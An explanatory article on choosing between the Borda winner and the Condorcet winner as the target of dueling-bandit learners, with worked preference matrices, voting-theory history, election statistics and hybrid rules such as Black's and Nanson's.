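# Borda winner or Condorcet winner: which option should a learner look for in pairwise preferences?

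## What are the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner?

The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are two definitions of the best option when the only evidence is comparisons between two options at a time. The Condorcet winner is an option that wins more often than it loses against each of the others. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of winning against the others. Both definitions come from the theory of voting and are named after two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Computer scientists now apply them to programs that learn from people's choices, for instance between two search results, two films or two answers from a language model.

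The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are often the same option. When they are not, whoever builds the learner has to decide which one it should search for.

### Duels and the preference matrix

Here, a learner is an algorithm that gathers data to find the best of K options. (The options are called "arms" in machine learning, after the levers of slot machines, and "candidates" in voting theory.) In each round, the learner picks two options for a "duel" and observes only which one wins, not by how much.

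Designers have a practical reason to collect duels instead of ratings. A customer who sees two films can usually tell which one she would rather watch, whereas a numerical score is harder to give and, as Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, more prone to error. With ratings, though, the best option is the one with the highest average, and averages can always be ranked. Duels are harder to turn into a ranking because pairwise preferences can form a cycle, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*.

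The preference matrix P has one row and one column for each option. The entry p(i,j) is the probability that option i wins a duel with option j. One of the two must win, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and a table for K options holds K(K−1)/2 independent numbers (six for four options, 4,950 for a hundred). The usual model also assumes that these probabilities stay fixed and that the result of one duel doesn't affect the next. If people can declare a tie, counting it as half a win for each option keeps the model to two outcomes, because on average this is the same as deciding the tie by a coin toss.

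The learner does not know P and has to estimate it. If i has won 116 of its 200 duels with j, the natural estimate of p(i,j) is 0.58.

Option i beats option j if p(i,j) is above 1/2. An option that beats its rival in this sense can still lose many of their duels, an average of 49 in a hundred if its probability of winning is 0.51. The margin of i over j is p(i,j) − 1/2, which is negative when i is the weaker of the two. Small margins make a problem hard because telling a probability of 0.51 from an even chance with any confidence takes thousands of duels. At a margin of exactly zero, no finite number of duels can settle which option is better.

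### The two definitions

A Condorcet winner is an option c with p(c,j) > 1/2 for every other option j. There can be at most one, since two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other. There may be none, for example if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

The Borda score of an option is its average probability of winning against the other K−1 options:

s(i) = Σ p(i,j) / (K−1), where the sum runs over all j other than i.

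Equivalently, s(i) is the probability that i wins a duel against an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the other options. A Borda winner is an option with the highest Borda score. There is always at least one, and there may be ties. The Borda gap of any other option is the highest score minus its own score.

Each p(i,j) is 1/2 plus a margin, so the Borda score of an option is 1/2 plus its average margin. The Borda winner therefore depends on the size of every margin, and a large win over one rival can make up for a narrow loss to another. The Condorcet winner is the option whose margins are all positive, however small they are.

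### An example with four T-shirt designs

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, gave an example in which the two winners are different options. They asked their readers to imagine a contest between T-shirt designs, with users who see two designs at a time and choose the better one. Take four designs, b, c, d and e. Design c beats each of the others with probability 0.51. Design b loses to c with 0.49 but wins every duel with d and every duel with e. Between the two weaker designs, d beats e with 0.6. Each row of the table gives one design's chances against the others:

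| | against b | against c | against d | against e | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | – | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| **c** | 0.51 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **d** | 0 | 0.49 | – | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **e** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.4 | – | 0.30 |

Every entry in the row of c is above 1/2, so c is the Condorcet winner. The score of b is (0.49 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83, the highest of the four, so b is the Borda winner. The Borda gap of c is 0.32, that of d about 0.47 and that of e about 0.53. In terms of margins, c has 0.01 against each rival, while b has −0.01 against c and 0.5 against each of the other two. (The probability of 0.6 between the weakest designs comes from Katariya, Jamieson and colleagues (2015), in conference slides also titled *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. The slides have 0.99 where the table above has 1, which brings the score of b down to 0.82 and changes neither winner.)

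Jamieson and colleagues deliberately chose extreme numbers, and they thought it was clear that b should win. Whether b should win depends on what the probabilities represent.

Technical papers define the Borda score in slightly different ways. Wu and colleagues also let each option duel itself, with probability 1/2 of winning, and divide by K instead of K−1. Under that convention, b scores 0.7475 and c scores 0.5075, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.32 to 0.24. All gaps shrink by the same factor, (K−1)/K, which is three quarters here, so the order of the options does not change. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) uses the plain sum, which also preserves the order. The choice matters when comparing numerical results between papers, because they may report Borda gaps on different scales.

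### From ballots to the matrix

Borda and Condorcet were thinking of elections in which each voter ranks all the candidates, not of duels. Such ballots also give a preference matrix, whose entry p(i,j) is the share of voters who rank i above j. This is the probability that a voter drawn at random would pick i when asked to choose between i and j.

One hundred customers with the following rankings would produce exactly the T-shirt table:

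- 51 customers rank the designs c, b, d, e
- 40 customers rank them b, e, d, c
- 9 customers rank them b, d, e, c

All 100 put b above d and e, 51 put c above everything else, and 60 (the 51 and the 9) put d above e.

In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate K−1 points for each first place, K−2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place. Design b gets 2 points from each of the 51 customers and 3 from each of the other 49, for a total of 249. Design c gets 3 points from each of the 51 and 0 from the other 49, for a total of 153. The totals for d and e are 109 and 89. Dividing these totals by 300, the most points a design could get, gives the Borda scores in the table: 0.83, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.30.

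For any set of complete rankings, the count by rank equals the average over duels, s(i), multiplied by a constant. A ballot gives option i one point for each option ranked below it, which is the number of duels i would win if that voter were the judge. Adding these points over N voters gives N times the sum of the p(i,j), which is N(K−1)s(i).

Other ways of awarding points do not have this property, and the choice of points can decide an election. *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with eleven voters and three candidates. If only first places count, the first candidate wins with five votes, against two and four. If voters give a point to everyone but their least favourite, the second candidate wins. Under the Borda count, the third wins by 12 points to 11 and 10. She is also the Condorcet winner, because she beats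 each of the others by six votes to five.

Daugherty and colleagues also prove that, among all rules that award points by rank, the Borda count is the only one whose result can be worked out from head-to-head data. They treat two rules as the same if one is a rescaled, shifted or reversed version of the other, and they exclude the trivial rule under which all options tie. Counting first-place votes fails this test, as two electorates of two voters each show. The voters in the first rank x, y, z and z, y, x, and those in the second rank y, x, z and z, x, y. Every head-to-head contest in both electorates ends one vote to one, so the preference matrices are identical, yet x has a first-place vote only in the first electorate and y only in the second. A learner that sees only duels therefore cannot find out which option has the most first-place votes, but it can find out which has the highest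 Borda score.

Not every preference matrix can come from ballots. If x always beats y, y always beats z, and z always beats x, the matrix is valid, but no ranking or mixture of rankings could produce it. Sports results can be partly circular in this way, and so can the choices of a person who judges different pairs by different qualities. We also can't tell from the duels alone what kind of process produced them. The T-shirt table could come from the hundred customers above, each with firm tastes, or from one customer who is unsure about c but certain that b is better than d and e.

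### From the French Academy to dueling bandits

Borda devised his count for elections to the French Academy of Sciences and published it in the 1780s. The Academy elected its members by this method alone from 1795 to 1800. The Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull had already described an equivalent procedure for electing an abbess in his 1283 novel *Blanquerna*, and in 1433 Nicholas of Cusa recommended points by rank for electing the Holy Roman Emperor, without success. Llull also studied head-to-head majority methods of the kind now named after Condorcet, but his manuscript on them was lost for centuries, and Condorcet rediscovered the idea.

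The two winners have also differed in real elections. In the nineteenth century, the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a version of the Borda count for filling a fellowship at his college, Christ Church. After voting, the fellows noticed that another candidate would have beaten every rival head to head, so they rejected the result and gave that candidate the fellowship.

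The question entered machine learning through the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and tries to find the best. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the version with duels, called the dueling-bandit problem, in 2009 for information retrieval. Early work on it made strong assumptions about the preference matrix. One was strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that the options can be ranked so that a higher option does at least as well as a lower one against every rival. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still. It gives each option i a hidden score θ(i), and the chance that i beats j is the logistic function of the difference in their scores: p(i,j) = 1/(1 + exp(θ(j) − θ(i))).

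The T-shirt table breaks both assumptions. Option c beats b more often than not, so strong stochastic transitivity would require c to do at least as well against d as b does, but c wins only 51 per cent of its duels with d, while b wins all of its own. Under the Bradley–Terry model, c's equal chances against b and d would mean that b and d have the same hidden score, so b would beat d only half the time instead of always.

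Later algorithms did not require a full order and assumed only that some option beats all the others. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that most existing work on the problem assumed a Condorcet winner. The paper instead looks for the Copeland winner, the option that beats the largest number of others.

*Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits* (Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues, 2013) extended the dueling problem to the preferences of a "mixed crowd", which brought it close to voting again. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) credits Urvoy and colleagues with being the first to suggest the Borda winner as a target for dueling bandits, but notes that they did so only in their experimental section, because ordinary bandit algorithms could already find it. These algorithms work because option i beats a randomly drawn opponent with probability s(i),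 so the learner can treat the result of each such duel as a reward for i and ignore the opponent.

Two years later, Jamieson and colleagues made the Borda winner their main subject. They said it had been neglected because the Condorcet winner is by definition preferred to it in a direct duel, and because the problem of finding the Borda winner seemed solved. They thought it deserved much more attention.

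Researchers still use both targets. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, develop one algorithm for each, for a learner that may compare more than two options at once. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) looks for choices that are fair to several users with different tastes. It assumes that each user has their own Condorcet winner and describes this assumption as common in the literature.

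## Why does a Borda winner always exist when a Condorcet winner may not?

The Borda score gives each of the K options a single number. Any finite list of numbers has a largest, so at least one option has the largest score and is a Borda winner. This is true regardless of where the probabilities come from, so it also covers the circular matrices that no set of ballots could produce.

A Condorcet winner must beat each of its K−1 rivals. The definition of a preference matrix doesn't guarantee that any option will do so, so ensuring a Condorcet winner exists requires an extra assumption. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) point out in *ANACONDA* that a total order is enough. If the options can be ranked so that each beats every option below it, the top option is the Condorcet winner. The Bradley–Terry model gives such an order whenever no two hidden scores are equal.

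The proof that a Borda winner exists also holds when preferences change over time. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) lets the preference matrix change arbitrarily from one round to the next. Each of the K options then has a total Borda score over all rounds, and one of these totals is the largest. Assuming a single Condorcet winner throughout would require the same option to beat every other option in every round, which defeats the purpose of letting preferences change.

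### Ties and infinite sets

The proof does not rule out ties, and many theorems about learning assume a single winner. Jamieson and colleagues assume one throughout because their formula for the number of duels divides by the square of each Borda gap, so a gap of zero makes the number infinite. Near-ties are also a problem. Before experimenting on one set of search data, they removed an option because its score was too close to the best and because it behaved unlike the others in ways that confounded their model.

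A learner is better off accepting any of the tied options. The main theorem of Saha and colleagues does not require a unique winner, because regret is defined by Borda scores, so playing either of two tied options adds the same regret.

Infinite sets of options are a more serious limit, because they may have no Borda winner. Suppose a search engine's formula has one adjustable weight, which can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1, and that a version with weight x beats a version with weight y with probability 1/2 + (x − y)/2. To average over the other options, we have to choose how to draw the opponents. If we draw them uniformly from the interval, the Borda score of x is 1/4 + x/2. The scores get arbitrarily close to 3/4, but no version reaches it, so there is no Borda winner. There is no Condorcet winner either, since every version loses to those with a larger weight.

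Allowing x = 1 solves the problem in this example. More generally, a Borda winner exists if the set of options is closed and bounded and the chance of beating any given opponent changes continuously with x, because the score is then continuous too and must reach its maximum somewhere. Both conditions are needed. If the version with x = 1 crashes and loses every duel, the set is still closed, but the scores climb towards 3/4 as x approaches 1 and then drop to 0 at x = 1, so no option has the highest score.

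*Copeland Dueling Bandits* conjectures that missing Condorcet winners are an even greater problem when there are infinitely many options, because cycles are already common in finite sets.

### A majority cycle

Three voters are enough to leave an election without a Condorcet winner. Let the first rank the options x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x:

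| | against x | against y | against z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **y** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **z** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/2 |

Each voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we pool the rankings. All three options get three points under the Borda count, so all three are Borda winners, and the count gives no reason to choose one over another. A Borda winner's score is never below 1/2, because the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and the K scores therefore average 1/2. The winner scores exactly 1/2 only when every option ties, as here.

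A small change breaks the tie. Suppose there are 300 voters, 100 with each ranking, and 20 of those who rank x, y, z move y above x. The chance that x beats y falls from 2/3 to 0.6, and nothing else in the matrix changes. The Borda score of x drops to 0.467, that of y rises to 0.533, and z stays at 0.5. Now y is the only Borda winner, although x still beats it and the cycle remains. A single voter making this switch would have been enough to break the tie in y's favor. At least 51 would have to switch for y to become the Condorcet winner as well, because a majority must prefer it to x.

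If no duel is exactly even and there is no Condorcet winner, the preferences must contain a cycle. Every option then loses to at least one other, so moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an option already visited, because the number of options is finite. But a cycle does not rule out a Condorcet winner, since an option outside the cycle may beat all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four options in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

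Real elections have produced cycles among the top candidates. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, in which Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If a ballot that ranks neither of two candidates above the other counts as half a win for each, the Borda order follows the sum of each candidate's margins. Resnick has 557 − 299 = 258 and Hutchinson has 299 − 46 = 253, so Resnick would narrowly have been the Borda winner. Hutchinson won the seat under the city's instant-runoff rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes.

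In the other American case they describe, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab would have been the clear Borda winner. She lost her head-to-head comparison with Robin Wonsley Worlobah, who won the seat, by only 15 votes and beat each of the other three candidates by at least 225. Her margins add up to 8,528, and the next-highest total was 6,632.

### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

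An algorithm designed to find a Condorcet winner may never settle on an option if no such winner exists. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports an experiment with five search rankers and no Condorcet winner in which the regret of one such algorithm kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

Voting theorists usually start from a model called impartial culture, in which each voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. With three options, a, b and c, and a very large number of voters, c beats both a and b with a probability of more than 1/4, because a voter who ranks c above a is more likely to rank c above b as well. The correlation between these two preferences is 1/3, which makes the probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. The same holds for a and b, and only one option can beat both others, so a Condorcet winner exists with three times this probability,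 or about 0.912.

With more options, the calculation becomes an integral over a normal distribution. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives it and shows that it agrees with a formula that Niemi and Weisberg published in 1968. Evaluating the integral gives:

| Number of options | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 7 | 63% |
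| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 100 | 9% |

*Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that under this model the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every option added and tends to zero. It also tends to zero for a small, fixed panel of voters. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits Robert May and Lisa Sauermann with showing that, with 2k − 1 voters and K options, the chance shrinks like K^(−(k−1)/k). With three voters it shrinks like 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of options roughly halves the chance.

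Liu and colleagues brought this line of work to language models, where the options are possible responses to a prompt and the voters are the annotators who compare them. They replaced impartial culture with the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero as responses are added, even if one response has a larger weight than the others. The chance that there is a cycle somewhere among the responses tends to one, and much faster. (Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses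 that grows.)

These theorems assume a model and treat the panel of annotators as the whole population. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn annotator prefers i to j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. The response with the largest weight is therefore the Condorcet winner in the full population. The cycles come from chance variation in a small sample. They matter to a company that asks the same three people to judge thousands of responses, but much less to a learner that draws a new person for every duel.

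Data from search engines give more direct evidence that Condorcet winners can be missing. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* compared 136 rankers, each of which orders web pages by a single feature, such as the PageRank score. For each pair, it merged the two rankers' results into one list and simulated which links a user would click, 400,000 times. It then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers at each size, and the share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

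But the full set of 136 rankers lacks a Condorcet winner under only one of three models of the user, in which people keep reading after finding a good page because they want to learn about many sides of a topic. The set has a Condorcet winner under the other two models, so whether one exists can depend on how people use the rankers.

Jamieson and colleagues also found no Condorcet winner in Microsoft's MSLR-WEB10k data. For each duel between two rankers, they drew two documents at random and used human relevance labels rather than simulated clicks. The ranker that agreed with the labels won, and a coin toss decided the duel if both or neither agreed. Their second dataset, MQ2008, has a Condorcet winner, but it is not the Borda winner.

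Political elections, by contrast, almost always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found one in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports that only 13 of 1,171 elections lacked one. The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average. Random rankings of seven candidates would produce a Condorcet winner 63 per cent of the time, but 98.7 per cent of the Scottish elections had one, so impartial culture describes these voters poorly.

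One reason is that voters often judge candidates along a common scale, such as left to right. Their preferences are single-peaked if each voter, comparing two candidates on the same side of her favourite, prefers the closer one. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. It beats any candidate to its left because the middle voter and everyone to her right prefer it, and they form a majority. The same argument works for candidates to its right. *Map of Elections* (2024) lists two other kinds of structured preferences that guarantee a Condorcet winner for an odd number of voters.

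The rate is lower outside politics. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 73.6 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service. These polls were small (those with a winner averaged 33 ballots for nine options), and exact ties can also rule out a Condorcet winner in small polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose collection includes sports results as well as votes, reports a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of cases. In another 8 per cent, some option ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, every option loses to some other, so there must be a cycle. For rankings of cities, the share with a Condorcet winner is only 37 per cent.

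A designer who has thousands of users choose between five finalists can probably count on a Condorcet winner, as in an election. The election figures are much weaker evidence when a learner has a hundred or more options, or when its users want different things from the same list, so in those cases it is safer not to assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

### Other targets that always exist

A common argument for the Borda winner, and the first that Jamieson and colleagues give, is that it always exists. This is a good reason not to rely on the Condorcet winner alone, but at least two other targets also always exist, and both coincide with the Condorcet winner when there is one.

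A Copeland winner, like a Borda winner, always exists because each option has a single score and at least one option has the highest. An option's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all K−1 rivals, and every other option loses to it, so a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only Copeland winner.

The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options, with probabilities chosen so that a draw from it has at least an even chance against any single rival. In symbols, the weights q(i) are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

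Σ q(i) p(i,j) ≥ 1/2 for every option j,

where p(j,j) counts as 1/2. To see why such a lottery exists, imagine a game in which two players each name an option and the one whose option wins the duel takes the point. The game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage if both play well. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player has a way of mixing the options that never does worse than even, on average, whatever the opponent names.

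If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always draws it, because any weight on another option would give the Condorcet winner a better than even chance against the lottery. Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, a lottery that always draws the same option must be drawing the Condorcet winner.

The 300 voters from the cycle show how the targets differ. The table gives the result when 0, 20 or 60 of the voters who rank x, y, z move y above x:

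| Voters who move | Condorcet winner | Borda winner | Copeland winner | von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | x, y and z tie | x, y and z tie | 1/3 each |
| 20 | none | y | x, y and z tie | x 5/13, y 5/13, z 3/13 |
| 60 | y | y | y | y |

In the middle row, the Borda winner is the only target that gives a single option. This is because it depends on the size of the margins, and y's loss to x is now narrower than the other two losses in the cycle. The Copeland winner depends only on how many others each option beats, which is still exactly one. The lottery also depends on the margins, but less obviously. Each option's weight depends on the margin between the other two, so when x's lead over y shrinks, z loses weight.

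A single winner is useful to a shop that can print only one T-shirt design. Yet 60 per cent of the voters still prefer x to y, and in a cycle, whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. The von Neumann winner avoids this only because it is a lottery over the options.

In practice, the Copeland and von Neumann winners tend to overlap. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that in 99.94 per cent of the matrices sampled from the 136 search rankers, at least one Copeland winner was among the options that the von Neumann lottery could draw. The Borda winner agreed with either of them less often.

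Saha and colleagues note that the Borda winner has a practical advantage over the Copeland winner, which a learner cannot identify without assuming some minimum gap between the pairwise probabilities and 1/2. If a probability moves from just below 1/2 to just above it, the Copeland count changes by a whole win, but the Borda score barely changes. This advantage concerns learning, and it would hold even if Condorcet winners always existed.

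Rules that always produce a winner are also easy to construct. In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. His rule produces a winner for every finite preference matrix, and among the four T-shirt designs it picks the Condorcet winner, c. Anyone who thinks b should win therefore needs a reason to prefer the Borda winner even when a Condorcet winner exists.

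## When do the two winners agree, and how far apart can they be?

The Borda and Condorcet winners are always the same option if the duels follow the Bradley–Terry model or, more generally, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Without such an assumption, the Condorcet winner can have the second-lowest Borda score.

### Agreement under strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose that there is a Condorcet winner, c, and that strong stochastic transitivity holds, so the options can be ordered such that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against every rival. Then c must be at the top of the order. An option above c would do at least as well against c as c does against itself, which counts as 1/2, but c beats every other option with probability greater than 1/2.

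To compare c with another option i, subtract their Borda scores and keep the duel between them apart from their duels with everyone else:

(K−1)(s(c) − s(i)) = [p(c,i) − p(i,c)] + Σ [p(c,j) − p(i,j)], where the sum runs over all j other than c and i.

The first bracket is positive because c beats i. Each term in the sum is zero or positive, because c is higher in the order and so does at least as well as i against each j. So c scores higher than every other option i and is the only Borda winner. Akash and colleagues give essentially this proof, but they state the assumption in an equivalent form for three options at a time. If i has at least an even chance of beating j, and j has at least an even chance of beating k, then i's chance of beating k is at least as high as both of those chances.

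This proof depends only on the comparisons between c and the other options, so the others can form a cycle. Suppose c beats x, y and z with probability 0.7 each, while x beats y, y beats z and z beats x with probability 0.6. No order of the four options satisfies the assumption, but c still has the highest Borda score, 0.7 against 0.43 for each of the others.

The Bradley–Terry model is one of the hidden-score models, in which p(i,j) = F(θ(i) − θ(j)) for some increasing function F, such as the logistic function. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that every model in this family satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. An option with a higher hidden score has a better chance against every rival, so hidden scores and Borda scores rank all the options in the same order.

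So if the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner differ under the true probabilities, no model of this kind can reproduce the preference matrix, whatever function F we choose. In a table of estimates, the winners may differ just because the sample was small.

A mixture of tastes can make the two winners differ. Each of the hundred T-shirt customers has a firm ranking, which amounts to a hidden score with no noise, but no single score fits all hundred together. Noise that varies from pair to pair can also make the winners differ. For example, every customer might rank the designs c, b, d, e after seeing them on a shirt, but the online photograph of c might be so dark that they almost guess whenever it appears. This could also produce the T-shirt table. Each design would then beat all those below it in the common order, but b would still be the Borda winner.

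We can infer much less from agreement between the winners than from disagreement, because they can agree even when no hidden score fits, as in the example with the cycle. Shah and Wainwright note that models such as Bradley–Terry often fit real comparisons poorly, so it helps to know what we can say without them.

### Borda scores average one half

The Borda scores in any preference matrix average 1/2. Each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs of options contributes p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, so the scores multiplied by K−1 add up to K(K−1)/2. Dividing by K−1 shows that the K scores add up to K/2.

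The Borda score of a Condorcet winner is an average of probabilities that are all above 1/2, so it is above 1/2 too. Because the scores of all the options average 1/2, at least one other option must score below 1/2, which means a Condorcet winner never comes last. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser always scores below 1/2. The highest score can't be below the average, so a Condorcet loser is never the Borda winner.

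Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, credit Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein with proving this second result for elections in 1976. They also show that it can fail if first places are worth more than the Borda count allows. In their example, fifteen voters rank three candidates:

- 4 voters rank them x, y, z
- 3 voters rank them x, z, y
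- 4 voters rank them y, z, x
- 4 voters rank them z, y, x

Eight of the fifteen voters put x last, so x loses to both y and z in pairwise comparisons. If the three places are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, x still wins with 36 points, against 35 for y and 34 for z. Under the Borda count, the places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the average total is 15. Then x gets only 14 points, and y, the Condorcet winner, wins with 16.

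### How low can a Condorcet winner come?

A score above 1/2 does not guarantee a high rank, because most of the other options can be above 1/2 as well. Suppose there are five options and c beats each of the others with probability 0.55. Three of the others, x, y and z, are evenly matched with one another and always beat the fifth, e:

| | against c | against x | against y | against z | against e | Borda score |
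|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **x** | 0.45 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6125 |
| **y** | 0.45 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6125 |
| **z** | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 | 0.6125 |
| **e** | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.1125 |

The Condorcet winner, c, ranks fourth of five by Borda score. Because e's score is very low, the other four can all be above average, and x, y and z gain more from beating e than they lose against c.

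The same pattern works for any number of options K ≥ 3. If c beats every rival with the same probability, it comes second from last whenever that probability is below 1/2 + 1/(2K). With a hundred options, a Condorcet winner that wins each duel with probability 0.504 can come ninety-ninth, which is the lowest rank possible because a Condorcet winner is never last.

Ordinary ballots can produce this result. In one example with 200 voters, 110 put c first and 90 put it last. All of them rank x, y and z above e, and half of each group orders these three x, y, z while the other half orders them z, y, x. These ballots give exactly the table above, so the Borda count puts c fourth even though 55 per cent of the voters put it first.

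*Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses the three-option version of the pattern in a problem where each option is a team that fills several positions. One team's chance of beating another is the average over the positions. For one position in the paper's example, the Condorcet winner beats both rivals with probability 0.55, while the second candidate always beats the third. The Borda scores for that position are therefore 0.55 for the Condorcet winner and 0.725 for the second candidate. The gap is much smaller between complete teams, at 0.615 for the Condorcet winner and 0.64 for the Borda winner, partly because both teams have the same person in the other position.

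When the two winners differ, the gap between their scores is always less than (K−2)/(2(K−1)). This is because the Condorcet winner scores more than 1/2, while the Borda winner wins less than half of its duels with the Condorcet winner and at best all its duels with the other K−2 options. The limit is 1/4 for three options and 1/3 for four, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of options grows. The gap of 0.32 between the T-shirt designs b and c is close to the largest possible with four options.

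### When is a Condorcet winner strong enough?

A Condorcet winner that wins by enough must also have the highest Borda score. It is sufficient that c wins every duel with probability at least 1 − 1/K. Its own score is then at least 1 − 1/K. Any other option beats c with probability at most 1/K, and even if it won all its other duels, its score would be no more than

(1/K + K − 2)/(K−1) = (K−1)/K = 1 − 1/K.

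Therefore, no option can score higher than c. If c wins each duel with probability strictly above 1 − 1/K, it is the only Borda winner.

This condition is demanding because it allows for a rival that always beats every option other than c. It requires a probability of 0.75 with four options, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. When the other options are more evenly matched, a lower probability can be enough.

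Let m be the smallest margin of c over any rival, and M the largest margin in any duel between two of the others. The average margin of c is at least m. Another option has a margin of at most −m against c and at most M against each of the remaining K−2 options, so its average margin is at most ((K−2)M − m)/(K−1). Comparing the two shows that c has a top Borda score whenever

m ≥ (1 − 2/K)M.

With ten options, if no duel among the other nine is more lopsided than 0.7 to 0.3, then M is 0.2 and c needs to beat each rival with a probability of only 0.66, a margin of 0.16. Setting M to its largest possible value, 1/2, gives the earlier condition of 1 − 1/K.

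In particular, the winners agree whenever c's narrowest win is at least as large as any win among the other options. The Borda count therefore picks the Condorcet winner in Daugherty and colleagues' eleven-voter election, where all three head-to-head contests end six votes to five, so m equals M. In the T-shirt table, c beats each rival by a margin of 0.01 and would need a margin of 0.25 to meet the condition.

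This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even if c's wins are narrow, it can have the highest score if no single rival has most of the large margins.

### Two rules that use both ideas

Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It never picks a Condorcet loser, because neither winner can be one. Fox and Bruyns mention it as an option for places that like the Borda count but worry that a candidate with a majority of first-place votes could lose. Such a candidate is always a Condorcet winner, so Black's rule would elect them.

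Because Black's rule switches to the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner, a small change in one duel can replace its pick with a quite different option. Suppose T-shirt design c beats e with probability 0.49 instead of 0.51. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, since b beats e, e beats c and c beats b. Black's rule now picks b, although c still beats b as often as before.

Edward Nanson, a mathematician who wrote about election methods in 1882, combined the two ideas differently. His rule works in rounds:

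1. Calculate the Borda scores and remove every option with a score of 1/2 or less.
2. Recalculate the scores of the remaining options, using only their duels with one another.
3. Repeat until one option remains. If all those remaining score exactly 1/2, they tie.

A Condorcet winner survives every round because it beats every remaining option, which keeps its score above 1/2. While other options remain, at least one of them must score below 1/2, and the rule removes that option. The process can therefore end only when the Condorcet winner is the one option left.

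In the original T-shirt example, only b and c score above 1/2, so the first round removes d and e. c then wins because it scores 0.51 against b. In the five-option example, the first round removes only e. The scores of x, y and z then fall from 0.6125 to 0.483 because their wins over e no longer count, while c keeps its 0.55, so the second round removes x, y and z, leaving c.

Nanson's rule and Black's rule can give different answers when there is no Condorcet winner. In the altered T-shirt table, where c loses narrowly to e, c still scores 0.503, just above 1/2. Nanson's rule again removes d and e first and then picks c, while Black's rule picks b. But when 20 of the 300 voters in the three-option cycle move y above x, only y scores above 1/2, so both rules pick y.

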